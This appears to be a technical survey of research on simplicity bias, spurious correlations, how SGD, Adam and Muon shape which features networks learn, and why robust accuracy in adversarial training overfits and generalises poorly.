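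In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one linear feature and 49 slab features, each of which determines the label by itself. Shuffling a feature's values among the examples breaks its link with the label, which tests whether a network used that feature. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was missing.

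The same happened with images. In the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The simplest slab feature, which has three intervals, suggests why. One class lies in the middle interval and the other in the two outer ones, so the outer class's positive and negative values cancel and the feature has no average correlation with the label. Early gradients depend mostly on such correlations, so they strengthen the linear feature and barely change the slab feature. Shah and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the weights on the linear feature grow to about √d times those on the slab feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden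 Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias more generally and establishes it for networks of this kind.

Simplicity bias can also produce an ordinary generalisation gap. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the slab features still determined the label perfectly. The networks reached 98% to almost 100% accuracy in training and 94% to 95% at test, and again used only the linear feature. They had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified, instead of learning the slab features. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and ℓ2 penalties did not change the result.

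Relying on one feature also makes a network easier to attack. To fool a classifier that uses all d features, an attacker needs a perturbation whose length grows like √d, but a fixed length is enough to fool a network that uses only one. In the experiments, the attacks used over 99% of the allowed perturbation on the simplest feature. This weakness affects training and test images alike, so it helps explain why attacks do damage, but not why robustness differs between training and test.

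These datasets have an obvious spurious feature, but *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. This can happen simply because one group is more complex for the model than another.

### A missing feature or an unused one

A network that fails on a minority group may not have learned the core feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished these cases using deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer. If worst-group accuracy becomes high after retraining, the earlier layers must already have contained the information. Delzer and Bender later tried the same method as a repair.

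A simpler test is to remove the spurious feature from the image. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They tested the networks on images with the usual backgrounds and on images with plain grey ones. The table gives worst-group test accuracies.

| Match in training | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
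|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognise the birds when the background was removed. It had learned the core feature, but the background overrode that feature in images that contained both.

Pretraining might have supplied that feature, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on MNIST-CIFAR and similar datasets. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and a new last layer could no longer distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy. It could still recover the core feature when the lower half of the image showed a second digit or an item of clothing,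 which are easier to learn. A network that doesn't use a core feature has therefore usually still learned it, except when that feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one and no training example separates the two.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always stop a model from relying on spurious correlations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on several kinds of data, including medical data, and found that the retrained models were still susceptible (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

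### Why sign-based updates keep a second feature

Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If Adam used only the current gradient, this division would leave just the gradient's sign, so every parameter would move by the same amount. Vasudeva and colleagues use this simpler method, called sign descent, as a stand-in for Adam.

Their data have two useful features. The positive class forms two clusters, centred at (μ₁, μ) and (μ₁, −μ), and the negative class forms one, centred at (−μ₃, 0). The first feature separates the classes fairly well with a vertical line, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster. The network is

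f(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_m · max(0, w_m·x)

where each a_k is fixed at 1 or −1 and training changes only the vectors w_k. With the loss −y·f(x), gradient descent moves neuron k in the direction

a_k · E[y·x · 1(w_k·x ≥ 0)]

where the last factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

For a neuron with a_k = 1, both positive clusters pull to the right, while one pulls up and the other down. If the neuron points slightly upwards, it responds more to the upper cluster, so a small upward pull remains. With clusters at (0.75, 1), (0.75, −1) and (−1.25, 0) and noise of variance 1, a neuron pointing 10° above the horizontal gets a gradient step that points only 5° above the horizontal, which turns the neuron towards the horizontal. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that under gradient flow every neuron ends up pointing straight right or straight left. The network then uses only the first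 feature, and its boundary is a straight line.

A sign-based step is equally long horizontally and vertically, so the same neuron moves at 45°. Neurons with a_k = 1 end up along (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on which side of the horizontal they started. For neurons with a_k = −1, the vertical steps alternate up and down and cancel, so these neurons end up pointing left. The resulting boundary is bent, like the best one.

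The proofs assume unlimited data, two input dimensions, equal noise in both directions and a loss that keeps falling as outputs grow on examples the network already gets right. With unlimited data there is no gap between training and test, so the theorems concern only which features a network learns.

Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that a bent boundary of this kind makes fewer errors than the straight one, but the conditions for this result don't overlap with those for the sign descent result. The sign descent result requires μ to be between 0.8 and 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. With equal noise in both directions, the error result requires μ to be at least 1.6 times the standard deviation. In a simulation where μ was three times the standard deviation, Adam still learned a bent boundary, and its test accuracy was 0.55 points higher than gradient descent's. The gains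 in their other simulations were similarly small, between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

### SGD and Adam in experiments

Vasudeva and colleagues found larger differences on images and text. In one task, training images of zeros had a red patch in the corner, those of ones and twos had a green patch, and the colours were swapped in the test images. They also used MNIST-CIFAR, with the digit matching the label in 95% of training images, and four subgroup benchmarks. In one of these, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. All figures except those in the first row are worst-group test accuracies.

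| Task | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patch colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, new last layer | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| Waterbirds | 71.95% ± 0.94 | 73.44% ± 2.57 |
| CelebA | 67.64% ± 3.09 | 68.19% ± 2.66 |
| MultiNLI | 54.38% ± 1.59 | 67.21% ± 1.93 |
| CivilComments | 43.72% ± 4.22 | 69.64% ± 2.18 |

Every test image in the patch experiment contradicts the pattern in the training data, so the experiment measures the effect of a distribution shift. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images and the Adam network on 84%, which suggests that SGD learned the simpler rule.

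On MNIST-CIFAR, Adam helped, but its network still misclassified about 86% of images in the worst group. Retraining the last layer greatly raised accuracy for both networks, so both had learned a good deal about the photographs without using it, and the Adam network had learned more. However, Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the core feature almost perfectly from ERM networks at the same 95% correlation, so the SGD figure of 71% may partly reflect how Vasudeva and colleagues trained their network. They used an initial learning rate of 0.001 for SGD, whereas Shah and colleagues used 0.05 on MNIST-CIFAR.

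On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage on the subgroup benchmarks therefore comes from the two language tasks, where developers rarely use plain SGD.

Unequal tuning could also explain some of these results. On the two image benchmarks, SGD used one learning rate and one ℓ2 penalty per dataset, both from an earlier study, while Adam used the best of four combinations of settings. On the language tasks, both optimisers were tested with four combinations, but SGD again used only one learning rate.

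Vasudeva and colleagues made a fairer comparison on a synthetic task, trying several learning rates for each optimiser. The core feature was a complicated function of eight binary inputs, and the spurious feature was a single input that matched the label 90% of the time. Adam had higher test accuracy than SGD with all four ways of choosing the starting weights. At comparable training loss, its lead ranged from 1.7 to 8.3 points, depending on how the starting weights were chosen.

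Other evidence favours SGD or shows no difference:

- On CelebA, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that SGD tended to give higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups than Adam. Results differed between datasets, and the study warns that using one fixed optimiser can make comparisons of methods unfair.
- Vasudeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which SGD generalised better than Adam on image data. They also cite a study in which the frequency of the noise added to the data determined which optimiser was more robust.
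- In adversarial training, *Generalist++* (2025) found that replacing SGD with Adam noticeably reduced robustness.
- Shah and colleagues found the same extreme simplicity bias with Adam as with SGD on their slab data.

The last result seems to contradict the theory, but the random rotation that Shah and colleagues applied to their synthetic data may explain it. The rotation mixed many features into each input coordinate. Adam rescales its steps separately for each parameter, and the proof for sign descent relies on each feature having its own coordinate. If this is the reason, Adam's advantage depends on how the input represents the features.

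The learning rate may matter as much as the optimiser. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues that large learning rates make networks less reliant on spurious correlations. A comparison that uses only one learning rate for SGD is therefore hard to interpret. But a better learning rate is not always enough, since Shah and colleagues included learning rates in their search and found none that removed the bias.

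### Slow progress on rare classes

Adam's advantage on text may have more to do with rare classes than with simple features. A language model predicts the next word or part of a word, and each possible prediction is a class. A few classes are very common, but the many rare ones together make up much of the data. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. SGD hardly reduced the loss on rare words, while Adam reduced it on words of every frequency.

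They explain this with a simple example in which each class k has its own parameter w_k, the loss is ½w_k², and π_k is the class's share of the data. Gradient descent with learning rate α gives

w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)^t · w_k(0)

With a step size of α = 1, gradient descent halves the parameter for a class with half the data in one step, but takes about 700 steps to do the same for a class with 0.1% of the data. A much larger α would make training unstable on the common class. Sign descent takes steps of the same size for every class, because a class's share of the data, π_k, changes the size of its gradient but not the sign.

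Kunstner and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier trained on data where all examples of a class are identical, the loss on class k falls like 1/(π_k t) under gradient flow, where π_k is the fraction of examples in class k. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on π_k.

The effect also occurs with images. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to MNIST, so that half of the data belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam improved on both halves. Both methods used the whole training set at every step, so random batches didn't cause the difference. Giving rare classes more weight also helped SGD, which fits the finding that reweighting can speed up early training.

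These results are mainly about training loss. A network that hasn't yet fitted its rare classes does badly on them both in training and at test, and one that fits them faster may only be memorising them sooner. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, the loss on held-out text followed a similar pattern. Slow progress in training could explain part of SGD's poor result on CivilComments, where its average accuracy over the groups was also 11 points below Adam's. It can't explain the failures of Sagawa and colleagues' ERM networks, which fitted almost every minority example.

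### Muon

Developers have used Muon, a newer optimiser, to train DeepSeek-V4 and other models. Muon treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of directions with different strengths, called singular values. If the gradient is G = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths, Muon's step is approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) studies spectral descent, a simplified version of Muon, in a linear model with three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Gradient descent learns the most common class fastest. When it has learned 31% of the solution for that class, it has learned 18% for the rarest. Spectral descent learns all classes at the same speed until each is complete, so the rarest class finishes first because it has the least to learn. When spectral descent has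 learned 75% of the solution for the most common class, it has learned 98% for the rarest. Both methods end at the same solution, so spectral descent helps only if training stops early.

Experiments with Muon itself show a similar pattern. On coloured digits, where the colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, Muon improved on the mismatched images much sooner than a sign-based method and a normalised form of gradient descent. It also did better on the rare classes of an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, again mostly early in training. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon learns rare classes more evenly than Adam.

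Learning every feature at once can also reduce test accuracy. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added to each MNIST training image one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, then tested the networks on images without it. At their peak, networks trained with SGD were more accurate than those trained with Muon or Adam, because SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer. With a brighter pixel, Muon did better than SGD. Simplicity bias therefore helps if the core feature is stronger than the spurious one, but hurts if it is weaker.

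In another experiment, a network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven different encodings and had to send each to one of seven outputs through a shared middle layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of encoding and output. Both SGD and spectral descent fitted these pairs perfectly, but only SGD also gave the right answers on the other 35. The shared layer learned with SGD had about four significant directions, as many as there were numbers. The layer learned with spectral descent had many more, which Dragutinović and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network had memorised each pair separately.

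## What is robust overfitting, and which training examples cause it?

Memorisation may also explain robust overfitting, the drop in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training. Several research groups have traced this drop to particular training images, but their descriptions of those images seem to conflict.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that a permitted perturbation δ can cause:

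min over θ of the sum over i of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ; x_i + δ, y_i)]

With a limit of ε on each pixel value, Δ contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. The inner maximum is a search for the worst version of one image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images found. PGD approximates the inner maximum by starting from a random δ in Δ and repeating the update

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ; x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

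where "clip" moves any entry outside the range back to the nearest limit. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of α = 2/255 with ε = 8/255. A pixel value can cross its whole permitted range in eight such steps, so the search has some room to change direction. The search starts afresh each time an image comes up, because the network has changed in the meantime. Each update needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the parameters, which makes training roughly eleven times as expensive.

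### A decline within one run

Rice and colleagues recorded robust test error throughout training on several image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of digits, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
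| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final errors are averages over the last five passes through the data. On ImageNet they varied by about nine points, so the increase is large but imprecisely estimated. Robust overfitting also occurs when the limit applies to the total length of the perturbation, though in that case the increase on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 points.

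The decline does not show up in clean accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021), robust test accuracy fell from 52.64% at its best to 44.92% at the end of training, while clean test accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82%. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) found that about 10.2% of test images were classified correctly under attack at the network's best point but not at the end, while 3.3% changed in the opposite direction. Without an attack, the final network still classified over 95% of the first group correctly, but a smaller perturbation was now enough to make it misclassify them.

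The decline starts soon after a drop in the learning rate. In the usual schedule, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value after 100 of 200 passes, and again after 150. Robust test error improves briefly after the first drop and then climbs. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate more gradually, the error curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and their best robust accuracy was lower than with a sudden drop. The drop therefore seems to speed up overfitting that would happen anyway, perhaps because smaller steps let the network fit fine details of individual images.

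Larger networks don't avoid robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues varied the width of a network, the widest networks performed better both at their best point in training and at the end, but at every width there was a large gap between the best and final performance. One can think of both extra width and extra training time as making a model more flexible, but only the extra training time hurt performance here.

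Early stopping is a simple remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of the network with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version they would have chosen by looking at the test set. None of the usual regularisers did as well when training ran to the end. The best ℓ2 penalty gave 55.2%, masking random patches of the training images gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. (A later section covers extra training data, which did improve on early stopping.)

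Early stopping also changed how researchers judged earlier progress. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, minimises

ℓ(θ; x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

so it penalises the loss on the clean image and any change that the attack makes to the output probabilities. Its published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 looked like a substantial advance on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, the error was 44.1% at the best point and 50.6% at the end. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES had come from choosing a good moment to stop. Why robust accuracy is so far below clean accuracy even at that moment is a separate question, which the next section takes up through the amount of data needed and the geometry of the optimiser.

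### The part played by hard examples

Early stopping avoids the decline but doesn't explain it. The training images that the network fits during that period offer a clue. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training and divided them into ten groups. Loss fell fastest on the easiest group early in training and on the harder groups late in training, when robust test error was also rising.

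Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same timing in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, where they ranked images by how often the network got them wrong. After the learning rate dropped, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall. Robust training accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed.

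Removing images gives better evidence of cause. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, scored each image by its learning stability, which is the share of passes in which the network classified it correctly under attack. They call images with low stability "low-quality", and many of these look ambiguous even to a person. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared after they removed the least stable 30% of images for PGD training, or 50% for TRADES. It usually remained when they removed random images instead, so the smaller training set does not explain the improvement.

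Removing hard images can also raise the best robust accuracy. When Lee and colleagues left out the 10,000 hardest images, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

The same images are useful in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest images:

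| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

An ordinary network learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, but an adversarially trained network learned almost nothing robust from the hard ones. Its accuracy under attack was below the 10% expected from random guessing.

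Lee and colleagues explain the contrast with a logistic classifier. Let u be an example's score for its correct class, measured as a distance from the decision boundary. The gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the probability given to the correct label. An attack reduces u by ε. For an easy example with u = 5, an attack with ε = 1 raises 1 − σ(u) from 0.007 to 0.018. For a hard example with u = 1, it raises it from 0.27 to 0.50. The attack adds far more to the gradient of hard examples than to that of easy ones, and the difference grows with ε. This fits the finding of Dong, Xu and colleagues that robust overfitting doesn't occur when ε is small.

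Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear models. They prove that if the data stay separable under attack, adversarial training converges to the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the hardest examples, those nearest the boundary.

Hard images can also be useful, however. Liu and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets, starting with the easiest images, and found that adding harder ones improved robustness as long as training stopped early. Lee and colleagues found that removing up to about 20% of the images helped, but robust accuracy began to fall when they removed more. The best cut-off changed with ε.

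### Fitting images without learning from them

Hard images could do harm by teaching the network something misleading, or because the network memorises them individually. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 5,000 hardest images. A network trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained only on the other 45,000 images scored 0%. When the 5,000 easiest images were left out of training instead, the network still classified many of them correctly under attack. The low accuracy on unseen hard images is partly due to how Lee and colleagues selected them, but the jump to 100% shows that the network fits these images without using any pattern it could have found in the rest of the data.

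Lee and Chung used a stricter criterion. They call a training image robustly unlearnable if 60 networks of the same architecture all misclassified it under attack. They trained these networks using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and tested each network at the point in training when it was most robust. For ResNet-18, a common image network, 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were robustly unlearnable.

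They then gave these 5,217 unlearnable images random labels and repeated PGD training. The network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on them, measured against the random labels, and its robust test accuracy followed the same path as before, including the decline. Giving random labels to the same number of learnable images made robust test accuracy much worse. Evidently, the correct labels of the unlearnable images contribute nothing to robustness.

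This test alone doesn't show that the unlearnable images cause the decline, because the curve would also stay the same if they had no effect. The evidence that they do cause it comes from a companion experiment, in which Lee and Chung took training sets of learnable images and replaced up to 20% of the images with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell more during training when the share of unlearnable images was larger.

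Their theory resembles the account of memorised minority examples in an earlier section. Each input in their model consists of several patches, one containing a robust feature and the others containing noise specific to that example. The network can represent the robust feature in most examples, but not in a few "unlearnable" ones. It first learns the feature it can represent, and the gradients from those examples fade. The unlearnable examples still have a high loss, so their gradients persist and strengthen the weights on their noise until the network memorises at least one of them. An attacker can then use the memorised noise direction to override the robust feature in new inputs. Lee and Chung prove that robust test error tends to zero without unlearnable examples but stays at about one half or more with even a small share of them.

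This outcome is easier to reach in the model than in practice, because the attack can change only the patch with the feature during training but can change anything at test. Part of the gap between training and test therefore comes from this difference in the attacks. In the experiments on real images, the attack could change every pixel during both training and test.

The number of unlearnable images also doesn't predict the size of the decline. The count falls from 5,217 for ResNet-18 to 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. Yet in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022), robust accuracy under a 20-step attack fell by 7.9 points for a ResNet-18 variant and by 8.2 points for the larger network. Fewer such images may cause the same decline in a larger network, or other images may contribute. Dong, Liu and Shang had to remove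 15,000 images, about three times Lee and Chung's set, before the decline disappeared, which suggests that other images contribute.

### Confidence in the label

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the one-hot labels used in standard training, which assign probability 1 to the right class and 0 to all others. They argue that a probability of 1 is too high for the worst permitted perturbed version of an image close to the decision boundary. One-hot labels therefore act like label noise on such images, even when the class is right.

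Dong, Xu and colleagues found that the same images tend to be hard for different networks. Between two networks trained with different random seeds, the rank correlation of the images' losses (Kendall's coefficient) was 0.85, which means that in about 92% of pairs of images, the same image had the higher loss in both networks. Networks trained with TRADES also memorised completely random labels on all of CIFAR-10, reaching nearly 100% robust training accuracy. PGD training failed to converge on the same data because its gradients changed too abruptly from step to step. It did converge when they began with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss.

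To discourage overconfidence, they kept a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalised the squared difference between this average and the prediction under attack. The decline in robust accuracy shrank from 7.72 points to 0.96, and the best accuracy rose from 52.64% to 55.79%. Ordinary label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability to other classes for every image, left a decline of 4.80 points, so letting the target depend on the image helps. But because the penalty applies to all images, the experiment doesn't show which images confidence is harmful for.

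Lee and Chung's work on adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a robust teacher network, suggests an answer. They measured the entropy of each teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images. For ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all classes are equally probable. Averaged over five distillation methods, students lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak when their teacher's entropy was 0.059, but only 0.53 points when it was 1.882. These two teachers also differ in other ways, but the pattern held across a larger collection of teachers. The teachers' own robustness was negatively correlated with that of their students.

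If correct labels on the unlearnable images help no more than random ones in the random-label test, the damage can't depend on label noise. It seems to come from the network fitting these images with high confidence, whether or not their labels are correct.

### Small losses or hard examples?

Yu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to images with a small loss, which seem like the opposite of hard images. They trained a network with ε = 8/255 and removed images according to their current loss. Robust overfitting remained when they removed images with a large loss at about the 100th pass, before the decline began, but disappeared when they removed images with a small loss from the start of training.

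Yu and colleagues then divided the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped and those whose loss became small only afterwards. Most of the decline came from the second group. The researchers suggest that the attack becomes too weak for these images as the network grows more robust.

These are probably largely the same images that other studies call hard. Liu and colleagues average an image's loss over the whole of training, and Dong, Liu and Shang count the passes in which the network classifies it correctly, whereas Yu and colleagues use the loss at a given moment. Suppose an image has a loss of 2.5 for the first 100 passes and 0.3 for the last 100. Its average of 1.4 could easily place it among the hard images, but its loss is small throughout the second half of training because the network has memorised it by then.

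Also, the losses called "small" here can be fairly high. Yu and colleagues set a minimum loss and tried to raise the loss of any image below it, to prevent overfitting without discarding data. On CIFAR-10 the minimum was 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22% for the right label. On CIFAR-100 it was 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%, when guessing would give 1%. An image can fall below these minimums even if the network barely classifies it correctly or misclassifies it.

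Their method also stops the network from fitting any image too closely, so its success doesn't show whether easy or hard images cause robust overfitting. One version shifts the parameters to raise the loss on the small-loss images before computing the gradient. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, fell only from 50.70% to 50.32%, while that of ordinary adversarial training fell from 47.99% to 42.08%. A simpler version multiplies the small losses by a factor. It seemed to work as well against a PGD attack, with 56.87% robust accuracy at the end of training, but AutoAttack reduced this to 26.93%, so this version is weak evidence about what makes a network robust.

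If hard images cause the decline, it is still unclear why removing the images with a large loss at the 100th pass did not prevent it, or at least make it much smaller. This may have removed only the most extreme cases and left many images of middling difficulty for the network to memorise later. Dong, Liu and Shang found that the decline shrinks gradually as more low-stability images are removed, which fits this explanation. Comparing the learning stability of the images in each of Yu and colleagues' loss ranges would test it directly. For now, the two accounts seem to differ mainly in when and how they measure difficulty, and it remains somewhat uncertain which hard images matter most.

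### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose another explanation in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, and suggest that late in training the network lowers its loss by relying less on the shared ones, which makes it less robust. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help to rule out a frog but don't separate a car from a truck. Wheels also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, and with one-hot labels this keeps the training loss from falling further.

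To measure this, they recorded how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to the score of the right class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each class, computed the cosine similarity for every pair of classes, and added up the positive values. On CIFAR-10, the total was 16.7 after ten passes, when robust accuracy was 36.9%. The total was 25.6 at the most robust point, with 47.8% accuracy, and 9.0 at the end, with 42.5%. With distillation, the total hardly changed between the most robust point and the end.

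A simple model shows why training might discard a useful feature. It has three classes, say cars, trucks and ships. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ when present and is zero when absent. The score for a class is w₁ times its own feature plus w₂ times the sum of its two shared features.

For a picture of a car, the car–truck feature adds equally to the scores for "car" and "truck" and cancels out, so the lead over "truck" depends on the car feature and the car–ship feature. The lead over "ship" depends on the car feature and the car–truck feature. The training loss looks only at the closer rival, so only the weaker of the two shared features counts, and its mean is μ − σ/√π. An attack lowers the lead by 2ε(w₁ + w₂), which leaves an average lead of

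w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

Training with an ℓ2 penalty maximises this lead minus the penalty. It sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, but keeps w₁ positive until ε reaches μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.36 and 0.5, so training at ε = 0.4 discards the shared features. Yet giving them the same weight as the class's own feature would raise the probability of beating a given rival under attack from 66% to 71%. Wei and colleagues also prove that with label smoothing, the weight on shared features can stay nonzero at a larger ε.

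The model explains how loss can be low without robust accuracy being high. But because it has no finite training set, it doesn't explain why robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. Wei and colleagues also appeal to memorisation to explain this difference.

Their account helps explain why robust overfitting became milder as ε rose from 8/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points after its peak with ε = 8/255, by 4.6 with 12/255 and by 3.2 with 16/255. This is harder to explain with the other accounts, because if larger perturbations make hard images harder, robust overfitting should keep getting worse as ε grows. The drop in the similarity total also shrank, from 16.6 to 10.2 and then 9.1. Wei and colleagues suggest that networks trained against very strong attacks learn fewer shared features and so have fewer to lose. The evidence is a correlation,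 however. Distillation changes how confidently a network fits its hard images as well as which features it uses, so the loss of shared features could be a consequence of memorisation and not a separate cause.

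## Why does robust accuracy generalise worse than ordinary accuracy?

Early stopping avoids the late decline in robust accuracy, but the network that Rice and colleagues stopped early still misclassified almost half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. Schmidt and colleagues' statistical explanation is that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy may be far too small for robust accuracy, whatever the training method.

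### How many examples robustness needs

They prove this for a simple model of data. Each input has d coordinates, and its label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is

x = y·θ + σ·g

where θ is a fixed vector of length √d that the learner doesn't know, and g is random noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy here. If the learner takes w = y·x from that example and predicts the sign of w·x for new inputs, the error is at most 1% with high probability. Robust accuracy needs more data. Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, where ε is between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼. Averaging y·x over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% if n is at least a constant times ε²√d. No algorithm can do much better. If θ is itself random and σ is a constant times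 d^(1/4), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, about as bad as guessing, when

n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d

For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, with every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1. After one training example, the score y·(w·x) of a new input is about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is nearly always right. The worst attack lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Most of w is noise, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700 and the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. The training example has a score of about 260,000, so the attack cannot change its classification. Ordinary accuracy therefore has almost no generalisation gap, while robust accuracy falls from 100% in training to about 50% at test. With ten examples, much of the noise averages out,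 so the attack lowers the score by only about 3,800 and the classifier is right on nearly all attacked inputs.

The lower bound holds for every algorithm because the attacker can cancel what can be learned from the examples. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of the positive class and adds it to inputs of the negative class. No algorithm trained on only those n examples can then distinguish the two classes. The attack stays within the limit if the largest entry of the estimate is at most ε, which is likely when n is below the bound.

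The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, each of the d coordinates is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need about √d times as many examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough. MNIST images are almost black and white, and with a fixed rounding layer, networks needed far fewer of them to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

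Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images. Clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. This supports the statistical explanation, but the theory only bounds the robust accuracy that any method can reach with n examples. It doesn't include training time, so it can't explain why a network's robust test accuracy falls late in training while the training set stays the same.

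### A penalty that grows with the input

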